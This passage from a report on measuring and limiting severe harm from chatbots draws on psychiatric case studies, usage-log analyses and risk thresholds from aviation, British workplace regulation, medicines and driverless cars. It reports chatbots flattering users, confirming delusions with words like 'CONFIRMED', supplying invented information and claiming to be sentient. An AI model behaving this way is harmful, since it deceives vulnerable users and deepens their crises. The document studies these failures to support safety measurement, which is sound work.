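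Even with a perfect grader, the test scores would not give f, because the test conversations are harder than ordinary ones. Suppose a model fails in 8% of hard cases like these and in 0.1% of easier ones. If 1% of real dangerous conversations are hard, f is about 0.18%. If 20% are hard, f is about 1.7%, more than nine times as high, although the model's test score is the same. To convert the test score into f, a company would have to know how common hard cases are, and it would have to find them with a detector that makes the errors described above.

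The estimates for real use come closer to f, but OpenAI gave only the reductions, not the starting rates. A 65% reduction could take bad responses from 10% of dangerous conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people who discuss suicidal plans in a week had one such conversation, 42,000 of them would get a bad response in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A company with that inclination would naturally publish a percentage reduction, which looks good whatever the starting rate was.

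OpenAI's next results, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), had the same gap. The company reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs of risk were spread over several conversations. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The post contains no new estimate of prevalence. It does report that ChatGPT can now keep short notes about earlier signs of danger for a limited time, which is useful because a request that looks harmless in one conversation may not be harmless after what the user wrote in another. Any measurement of f that grades conversations separately will miss failures of this kind.

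Outside tests also have problems. Torney, who runs the AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, lists several in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that apply to the whole field, including the institute's own work. A scripted persona may not behave as a real teenager would. The person or model judging the responses may be wrong about what harms a child. Most tests send messages directly to the underlying model, which leaves out the filters, crisis messages, memory and parental controls of the actual product. The institute's testers use real accounts instead, but a full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the assessment comes out.

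An independent study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026 examined how ChatGPT answered test messages with psychotic content. The researchers judged that every version they tested gave inadequate responses too often to meet the standards of medicine or public health, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations*. This result is also a rate per test prompt, so it is evidence that the problem is real, but it does not provide a value for f.

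### Harmful patterns in real conversations

The largest study of harmful patterns in ordinary use is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

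The researchers found that about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. Some users collected what they took to be evidence of a conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as somebody in an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

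Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably the closest published figures to a rate of harm in ordinary use, although sending a regrettable message is much less serious than severe harm as defined here. The researchers think their estimates are probably too low, because people who later regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

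The estimates could also be too high. The researchers give a range of 0.045% to 0.052% for distorted beliefs, but this accounts only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes. In their check against human ratings, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. If the classifier rates a conversation "severe" and a person would rate it "moderate", that counts as agreement in this check. If moderate cases made up 1% of conversations and the classifier rated one in 20 of them as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a "severe" rate of 0.05%.

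Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A limit on the share of conversations with this potential would therefore become easier to meet whenever more programmers started using the chatbot, even though vulnerable users would be no safer. A company could avoid this by setting limits per user or by applying separate limits to personal conversations.

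Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. This matches what happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Among conversations with user feedback, the harmful patterns also became more common over the year to late 2025, particularly after May. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves feedback had changed.

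Because of privacy restrictions, the study covers only single conversations. By contrast, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the complete logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, more than 20,000 per person on average. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Only 69 of the users' messages expressed suicidal thoughts, so a test that sampled a few messages from each person would probably have missed them.

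These logs show how chatbots behaved towards people who came to harm. The formula also requires the probability that someone comes to harm when a chatbot behaves this way, which the logs can't provide because the study left out people who had similar conversations and were fine.

### Whether the response caused the harm

To measure c, researchers must know what happened to the user afterwards and what would have happened if the chatbot had responded well. Companies usually know neither. When a user in crisis stops writing, the logs look the same whether that person has recovered, moved to another chatbot or died. Lawsuits supply some of the missing detail, and by February 2026 a California court had brought together a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT in one proceeding. But people sue after something terrible has happened, so the cases do not show how often similar conversations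 ended well.

The severe harms that chatbots might cause also happen without them. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year whatever chatbot they used. Among 800 million users, that is 80,000 deaths. The hypothetical limit of one additional severe harm per 20 million users would permit 40 more. Chance alone would move the yearly total by several hundred, so even a company that recorded every death among its users could not tell from the total whether it had met the limit.

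Psychiatrists face the same question with individual patients. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in someone otherwise unlikely to develop it. Or it may make psychosis start sooner or become more severe in people who would have developed it anyway. If the use is only a symptom, a better chatbot would not have prevented any of the harm.

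Doctors at UCSF treated a woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had no history of psychosis, but she had hardly slept for days, was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life and that she was not crazy. Even with the full chat log and a clinical history, nobody can say how she would have fared if the chatbot had given only the warning.

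Two hospital systems have searched their records for more cases. Researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Those 38 are about 0.07% of all the patients, but the rate of harm among chatbot users is unknown because the researchers did not know how many of the patients used a chatbot. The search could find only cases in which a patient mentioned using a chatbot and staff wrote it down.

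Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, believes there are many more cases than these 38. That is plausible, but some of the 38 patients may also have got worse anyway. The researchers emphasise that they have not shown a direct causal relationship. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

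*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose records, up to April 2026, mentioned AI in a relevant way. Raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it, and a keyword search alone would have counted them as cases. Raters judged that the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition in 64% of the patients with AI psychosis. About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among the other patients.

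Most of the cases at Vanderbilt came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers note that this model was more sycophantic. But over the same period many more people started using chatbots and doctors became more likely to ask about them, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular contributed. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of language models, concludes that reports of this kind can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does.

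### What linked health records could show

Researchers could learn much more if they could see a person's conversations and medical history together. López González describes a study in which UCSF and Stanford University plan to compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness with their medical history and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or, in the case of children, alert parents. This would mainly improve e. It would probably not settle c, because becoming ill may itself lead a person to use a chatbot more, and the logs would show heavy use before the crisis whether or not that use did any damage.

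Companies often give a new version to some users before others. If they chose those users at random, illness could not affect who gets which version. Researchers with permission to link both groups to hospital records could then compare admissions, and any difference beyond chance would be due to the version.

Such a study is far easier among people at high risk. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary users has an emergency psychiatric admission each year, and that a worse model raises this rate by a tenth. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need to follow about 1.6 million people in each group for a year. If they instead studied people with a psychotic illness, 20% of whom were admitted each year, they would need only about 6,500 in each group to detect the same proportional rise, to 22%.

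Researchers could give half of a group of people with psychosis extra safeguards and leave the others with the ordinary product, but no ethics committee should let them give the group a model that the researchers suspect is dangerous. Even with the safer design, a person who believes that the government is watching them is unlikely to agree to share their chats and medical records. The study would also miss cases if it only included people who already have a diagnosis. More than half of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode, so if those figures are typical, it would miss most cases.

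### Trials with real users

A company that cannot link health records can still watch for signs of distress in an A/B test. OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test measured what users liked. A test that measured signs of psychosis or mania would be a better guide to safety, but it would have to be very large.

Suppose that a new version raises the share of users who show these signs in a week from 0.07% to 0.08%. Among 800 million users, that is 80,000 more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 1.2 million users in each arm of the test. This follows from the standard formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

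**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference requires about four times as many users. If the rate doubled to 0.14%, about 34,000 users in each arm would be enough to detect the change.

The figure of 1.2 million assumes a perfect detector. With the imperfect one described earlier, false alarms would add noise to both arms, and the company would need about 3.2 million users in each. The two arms together would still be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could run such a test. A smaller developer might not have enough users, although its model could be just as dangerous to each user.

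No trial could directly detect severe harm at the level of the hypothetical limit. If 10 in 100,000 people would die by suicide each year without the new version, and the new version adds one death per 20 million, each arm of the trial would need more than 600 billion people. A company can therefore check a limit this strict only by estimating e, f and c separately, and the result will be no better than its estimate of c.

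Even a large trial can also mislead if the update changes how much users disclose. Users who trust a new version more may tell it more about themselves, which would raise the measured rate of distress even if nobody was worse off. A colder model could lower the rate by making users disclose less. So a rise in the measured rate is a reason to read some of the conversations, or have a model grade them, before deciding that the update is harmful.

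### Estimating rare failures before release

Before release, a company can test f directly by giving the model many situations and counting failures. If it sees no failures in n independent trials, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above roughly 3 ÷ n. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, it therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. The exact condition is that a model with that failure rate would pass every trial only 5% of the time:

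**(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 299,600**

A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 474,000. The grader must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly marked one good response in 1,000 as bad, it would report about 300 failures in 300,000 trials of a model that never failed, and people would have to check them all.

Most limits on f would be less strict than this. In the example from the first section, the model was allowed to respond badly in at most 0.5% of dangerous situations, and about 600 trials without a failure would show that it met this limit. Testing random conversations would take far more trials, because only a few users are in danger. But the trials must resemble real dangerous situations, and a model that is only slightly better than the limit will need many more of them, because it will fail some.

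Several methods can estimate a rare failure rate from fewer trials. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that got a safe answer in a test might get an unsafe one later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* therefore estimates the probability of an unsafe answer to each query, takes the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolates from them to a much larger number of queries.

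Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer that saw no harmful answers in its 1,000 test queries would still have good reason to expect some after release.

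When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. This is impressive for an extrapolation, but a factor of ten matters a great deal for a limit on harm, because in the earlier example it is the difference between 10 severe harms a year and 100.

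The method has other limits. It bases a trend on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can make the forecast inaccurate. A large chatbot gets billions of queries, but the researchers extrapolated at most a thousandfold because checking a larger forecast would have been too expensive. They also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as those in the test. They tested requests for dangerous information and multiple-choice questions about a model's conduct, which are quite unlike an hours-long conversation with a lonely person.

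Developers can also estimate how often a rare failure occurs by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, the answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would miss a failure that rare about 95% of the time.

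This gives the risk for one query, so a developer still has to know which queries vulnerable people will send. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. The estimate can be too low if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version seldom does. For example, researchers may learn little about a model that fails by being too warm from a version that is unsafe because it is rude and reckless.

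Replaying real conversations is probably the most promising way to measure harm in conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next response, and checked it for misbehaviour. This avoids much of the problem of choosing realistic test cases, because real users wrote them. Outsiders without a company's logs can start with public collections of chats, though these do not represent a product's actual users. The method works least well when a model uses tools, because researchers may have to reconstruct the original files and websites.

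Replay is also less suited to detecting faults like sycophancy, because the older model helped shape every conversation in the logs and the new one adds only a single response. If the new model is more flattering, its users may, over weeks, have conversations unlike any in the logs. A company could use a simulated user to continue each conversation from where the log stops, but that user might not behave like a real one.

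Replay lets the company forecast a failure rate before release and then compare it with what happens. In the example from the first section, about 38,000 people reach a dangerous situation each week. If the company had forecast bad responses in 0.5% of those situations, it would expect about 190 in the first week. A true rate of 2% would produce about 770. Even a mediocre detector should reveal the excess, and the company could roll the update back before the expected number of additional deaths or serious injuries reached one.

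## How other industries choose a tolerable rate of harm

A company that can forecast how much harm an update will do must still decide how much is too much. Other industries have made such decisions for decades, in at least four ways. Aviation regulators set an absolute limit, and Britain's workplace safety regulator sorts risks into bands. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with human drivers.

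### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a failure in an aircraft's systems to be more likely if its effects would be less severe. The first three columns below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for manufacturers. The last column applies the same rates to a chatbot that a billion people each use for 15 minutes a day, or about 91 billion hours a year in total.

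| Class of failure | Effect on people | Highest probability per hour | Events a year at 91 billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 910,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 9,100 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion | 91 |

The strictest figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that a plane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an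 equal share:

**1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000**

This limit therefore rests on an approximate accident rate and two rough guesses. The FAA has kept it because planes designed under it, together with other rules, have proved acceptably safe. An AI company's first limit could be similarly rough, as long as the company corrected it with experience. But aviation regulators had an accident rate to start from, and nobody has one for chatbots. According to the OECD's summary of a meeting during the AI Action Summit, some participants raised this problem, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

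A limit of one in a billion per hour would allow far more catastrophes from chatbots than from a type of plane, because people use chatbots for many more hours. The FAA intends a catastrophic failure to be so improbable that nobody expects it during the whole operational life of a type of plane. If a type flies 50 million hours in total, that rate gives each such failure about a 5% chance of ever happening. For chatbots, the same rate would produce 91 events a year. A conversation that ends in one person's death would not fall into the strictest class, because the FAA defines a catastrophe as at least two deaths.

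An hour is also a poor measure of exposure to a chatbot, because an hour spent on a spreadsheet carries almost none of the risk of an hour spent discussing suicide. Under an FAA rule for a similar problem, if a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer should meet the limit in those phases rather than average the risk over the whole flight. Suppose that a chatbot responds badly in 0.5% of dangerous situations, and that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. Averaged over all conversations, it fails in one in two million, but in dangerous conversations, such as those with suicidal users, it fails in one in 200.

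The FAA supplements its probability limit with other rules. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and a favourable calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. For some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability limit, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. Conversations with AI models vary at least as much as evacuations, so a company could similarly require certain safeguards where it cannot estimate a rate of harm.

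### The British bands

The Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits, for members of the public who have it imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

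Under ALARP, an organisation compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and deliberately favours safety. In 2001, HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing one death. By that measure, a precaution that prevents ten deaths a year is worth £10 million a year, but an organisation could not reject it for costing £12 million, because the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE stresses that the benchmark is not the value of anybody's life, and it considers higher figures appropriate for risks that people particularly dread.

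HSE calls its numbers guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

### A billion users

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a billion is a realistic round number. If a chatbot with a billion users raised each user's annual risk of death by 1 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable, it would cause 1,000 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000, the limit of what HSE tolerates for the public, it would cause 100,000. The hypothetical limit used earlier, one severe harm per 20 million users, would allow 50 severe harms.

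The upper limit, an added risk of 1 in 10,000, is unsuitable for suicide because it would double the rate if, as assumed earlier, 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year anyway. An added risk of 1 in a million would raise the rate by only 1%, but would still mean 1,000 deaths among a billion people.

HSE might still take those deaths into account, because organisations must reduce even a broadly acceptable risk further where this is reasonably practicable. If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, a safeguard that prevented half of the 1,000 annual deaths would be worth £500 million a year, enough to justify a great deal of testing and human review. A safeguard's benefit grows with the number of users, while its development cost grows much less, so ALARP becomes more demanding as a chatbot becomes more popular.

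In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. This was below HSE's broadly acceptable limit, but HSE still took enforcement action and ran publicity campaigns, partly because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for a simple safety check. At the same rate, a chatbot with a billion users would cause about 660 deaths a year.

### Risk per person and total deaths

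A limit on each person's risk can reach the opposite verdict from a limit on total deaths. Suppose that one rule allows a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per user per year, and another allows each product to cause up to 50 deaths a year:

| Product | Users | Risk per user per year | Deaths a year | Limit per person | Limit on total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companion app | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | Fails | Passes |
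| Large chatbot | 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 | Passes | Fails |

The companion app causes few deaths only because it has few users. Each of them faces a risk that HSE would not normally let anyone impose on them. Each user of the large chatbot faces 1/200 of that risk, but the chatbot causes 50 times as many deaths. If ten companies each ran a tenth of it, each would still cause 100 deaths and fail the second rule. If 20 or more companies shared it equally, they would all pass, although just as many people would die.

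HSE recognises that a low average risk may add up to an unacceptable total, but its example is a railway disaster, in which the deaths happen together. Its numerical limit for large numbers of deaths also concerns single events, and it has no equivalent for large numbers of separate deaths. Under this limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based the limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

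Average risk also doesn't show how the risk is distributed among users. If all 1,000 deaths occur among the 1% of the chatbot's users who reach a dangerous situation, those 10 million people each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, the most that HSE tolerates, while everyone else faces none.

To avoid this, HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to a hazard, and uses several such people if different groups face different dangers. One reason is to stop employers from claiming that a job is safe because they keep replacing the workers before anyone is exposed for long. A chatbot company could limit the risk to each of three hypothetical users: a teenager with suicidal thoughts, an adult with early signs of psychosis, and an isolated person who talks to the chatbot for hours every day.

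American rules for space launches limit both the total risk to the public and the risk to any one person. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety limits, each launch may carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the public as a whole and 1 in a million for the most endangered individual. For a chatbot, a fixed limit on the risk to the most vulnerable users would prevent the company from sacrificing them for everyone else's convenience. The total risk seems more useful as a guide to how much to spend on safeguards than as a pass-fail test, because it grows with the number of users, and a fixed limit would penalize a company for making a safe product popular.

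### A weight-loss drug that Europe suspended

Medicines regulators judge a drug by whether its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. It may approve a drug only for some patients, require more studies or impose measures to reduce the risk. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) covers decisions before and after approval. Decisions after approval matter because, as the FDA acknowledges, some uncertainty about rare serious harms is inevitable when it approves a drug.

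The weight-loss drug Acomplia shows how a regulator can change its mind. The European Union authorised it in June 2006, alongside diet and exercise, for patients who were obese, or overweight with other risk factors. It carried warnings about depression from the start. By October 2008, the European Medicines Agency had found, partly from studies completed since the authorisation, that patients taking the drug had about twice the risk of psychiatric disorders of those taking a placebo. Serious disorders also appeared to be more common than in the earlier trials, as PharmaTimes' *Sanofi’s Acomplia looks doomed after EU suspension* (2008) reported. The agency recommended suspending the drug.

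The agency had first tried to protect the patients most at risk by telling doctors in 2007 not to prescribe Acomplia to people taking antidepressants, but some doctors continued to. The agency's statement, republished in Xagena's *Risk of psychiatric side effects is approximately doubled in patients taking Acomplia* (2008), explains that nobody could identify the patients at higher risk, so further restrictions would probably not have made the risk acceptable.

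This reasoning applies quite well to chatbots. If a company can reliably recognise users in danger, it can give them a safer model and let everyone else keep the one they like. Otherwise, it may have to withdraw the model from everyone. Chatbots have an advantage over drugs because a system can look for signs of danger during a conversation. But a doctor can usually refuse to prescribe a drug, and Acomplia still reached patients who should not have taken it.

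The balance of benefit and risk is harder to apply to AI. An obese patient who took Acomplia bore the risk and also stood to lose weight. With a chatbot, the benefit may go to a programmer and the harm to somebody with a delusion, so weighing total benefit against total harm can justify almost any harm to a small group. A company could reduce this problem by judging each use separately, as medicines regulators do. The model's better code would then not count in favour of its flattery in conversations about relationships. Little else would count in its favour either if a less flattering model helped people equally well.

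Regulators also had a randomised comparison with a placebo, which is far better evidence than anyone has about chatbots and suicide. They still reached different decisions at different times. The FDA had already refused to approve Acomplia in 2007 over safety concerns (Los Angeles Times, 2008). A twofold risk also doesn't set a fixed limit on harm, because the number of extra patients who become ill depends on how common the illness is without the drug. A drug that prevents many heart attacks might be worth it if 2% of patients become ill instead of 1%, but probably not if 20% do instead of 10%.

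### Driverless cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

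To make the comparison fair, Waymo took the human crash rate from police reports and official estimates of miles driven, and counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its own cars used, excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it also raised the human rate for those crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

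The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters more. Human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 90% below the rate for human drivers there, but would be 66% below the rate for human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect "apples-to-apples" comparison exists. Quartz (2026), writing about an earlier set of the data, noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

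Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but it was measured after release. Waymo says it uses other methods, set out in its safety case, to decide whether its cars are ready. A limit of "no worse than a human driver" would have allowed more than 1,000 injury crashes over the distance in which Waymo's cars had about 180. Such a limit gives a company that is already far below it no reason to prevent the remaining crashes.

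Miles are a good unit because a passenger who does not take a Waymo will often make the same trip with a human driver. A conversation with a chatbot has no such obvious substitute.

### What to compare a chatbot with

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the alternative. Suppose that, of every 100,000 people who discuss a crisis with a new model, 30 suffer severe harm within a year, and that researchers somehow knew how many would have done so otherwise:

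| Alternative | Severe harms per 100,000 people | The new model, at 30, is |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | 40 | Better |
| No help at all | 35 | Better |
| A search engine | 32 | Better |
| A trained human helper | 10 | Worse |

"No chatbot" has no row of its own because it is a mixture of the last three rows. Without the chatbot, perhaps 30% of these people would get no help, 50% would use a search engine and 20% would talk to a trained helper. About 28.5 per 100,000 would then suffer severe harm, so the new model is slightly worse than no chatbot, even though it is better than what 80% of its users would otherwise have had. The new model would be better than no chatbot if only 10% would have talked to a trained helper and the rest would have got no help.

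The right comparison depends on the decision. For an update, it is usually the current model, because users will keep using that model if the company holds the update back. To decide whether a chatbot should discuss suicide at all, a company needs to know what its users would do instead. A human helper is the right standard for a product sold as a substitute for therapy, but it would be too strict for a general chatbot whose users often have nobody to talk to late at night.

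Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot also subtracts lives saved from lives lost. If a chatbot prevents 200 suicides and contributes to 100, its net effect is good, so a limit on net harm would never require any change. The formula in this report does not subtract lives saved, because c compares a bad response with a good one from the same chatbot. This seems right for deciding whether to release a model, since the company can usually correct the bad responses and keep the good ones. The lives saved matter more if the only choice is to withdraw the product.

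Companies lack the data for most of these comparisons. Police record crashes by human drivers, but nobody records how often a friend responds badly to someone who is suicidal. A company could collect some of this data by giving the same test conversations to its model, crisis-line staff and ordinary people, and asking clinicians to grade the replies without knowing who wrote them. This would estimate f, the chance of a bad response, for humans, but not the harm that follows.

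### Whether users consent

According to HSE, people accept much higher risks when they choose them than when others impose them and they cannot control them. Koessler and colleagues note that consent can be a criterion for accepting a risk. Nobody has to use a chatbot, so one could argue that the British limits on risk to the public are too strict for chatbots.

That argument works best for an informed adult who deliberately chooses a riskier model. The paying customers who selected GPT-4o after August 2025 came closest, although some may have been too attached to the model to judge it well. The argument works badly for behaviour updates. Users who opened ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 had agreed to use the product, but had not chosen its new sycophantic personality or heard that it might be dangerous. Someone who becomes delusional during a conversation also gradually loses the ability to reconsider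 their choice.

Safety rules are often stricter for children than the rate of harm alone would suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that offer certain adventure activities to the young, even though such deaths had been rare. In an American example from Koessler and colleagues, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk they pose to places such as schools and hospitals. An AI company that followed these precedents would set a lower limit on harm to teenagers than to adults, and would not treat a teenager's decision to open an account as consent to the risk.

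### When one update reaches everyone

Aviation can achieve very low failure rates by combining systems that fail independently. If two such systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a flight, both will fail on about one flight in 10 billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 flights, both will fail at least that often, and the backup adds little protection. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

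A chatbot's safeguards may share weaknesses too. Suppose a model responds badly in 2% of dangerous situations and a separate filter misses 5% of those bad responses. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, users receive a bad response in 0.1% of dangerous situations. But if the company trained both on the same written guides, both may miss an unusual way of talking about suicide. If the filter therefore misses half of the model's bad responses, users receive a bad response in 1% of dangerous situations, ten times as often.

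Users' risks are also connected, because all users get the same update. Suppose two chatbots each have a billion users and an average risk of death of 1 in a million a year. The first causes close to 1,000 deaths every year, through unrelated failures. The second causes none in most years, but has a 1% chance each year of releasing an update that causes 100,000. A limit on average risk would not distinguish between them. But if a faulty update counted as a single event, the second would exceed HSE's limit for industrial accidents, because a 1% annual chance is 50 times the frequency that HSE considers intolerable for 50 deaths or more.

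To meet that rule with five updates a year, a company would have to keep the chance of such a disaster below about 1 in 25,000 per update, which no test could demonstrate. Limiting how many people a bad update can reach is more practical. An update that would cause 100,000 deaths a year if everyone had it would cause about 3,800 in two weeks, but only about 38 if a random 1% of users had it. A gradual release works less well for harm that takes months to develop, because everyone will probably have the update before the first signs appear.

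## Whether companies should put a number on acceptable harm

A company could forecast the harm from every update and release each one gradually without ever writing down how much harm it would tolerate. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. argue that AI developers should write this limit down before they see any results. Both papers are mainly about mass harm, but most of their reasons apply to severe individual harm too. There are serious objections, but several of them apply only to a number without the right rules around it.

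### What a limit adds to an estimate

A company can estimate harm without having to act on the estimate. Suppose its analysts forecast 40 severe harms a year from an update due out on Tuesday. Staff who have worked on the update for months will find reasons why 40 is not many for a product with 200 million users, and they may sincerely believe those reasons. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. If the company had already set a maximum of 10 a year, the same staff would have to argue openly for breaking a rule.

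Koessler and colleagues also expect limits to make spending on safety more consistent. If one team would pay $5 million to prevent a severe harm and another would pay only $500,000, the company could prevent more harm for the same money by moving some of it to the second team. But they concede that the company could discover this from estimates alone, so the argument supports estimating harm rather than setting a limit. Another advantage of a limit is that the company can choose how to meet it, whether with a filter, a new system prompt or retraining, and can switch when a better method comes along.

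Campos and colleagues describe how a developer can apply a limit in practice. The developer sets its tolerance, then picks one measure of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work, and links the two with an if-then rule. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a specified level of computer security.

A chatbot company could do the same with the first section's 0.5% maximum for bad responses. If the model responds badly in 2% of dangerous situations, a separate filter must stop at least three-quarters of those responses. If the filter stops only half, the company holds back the update.

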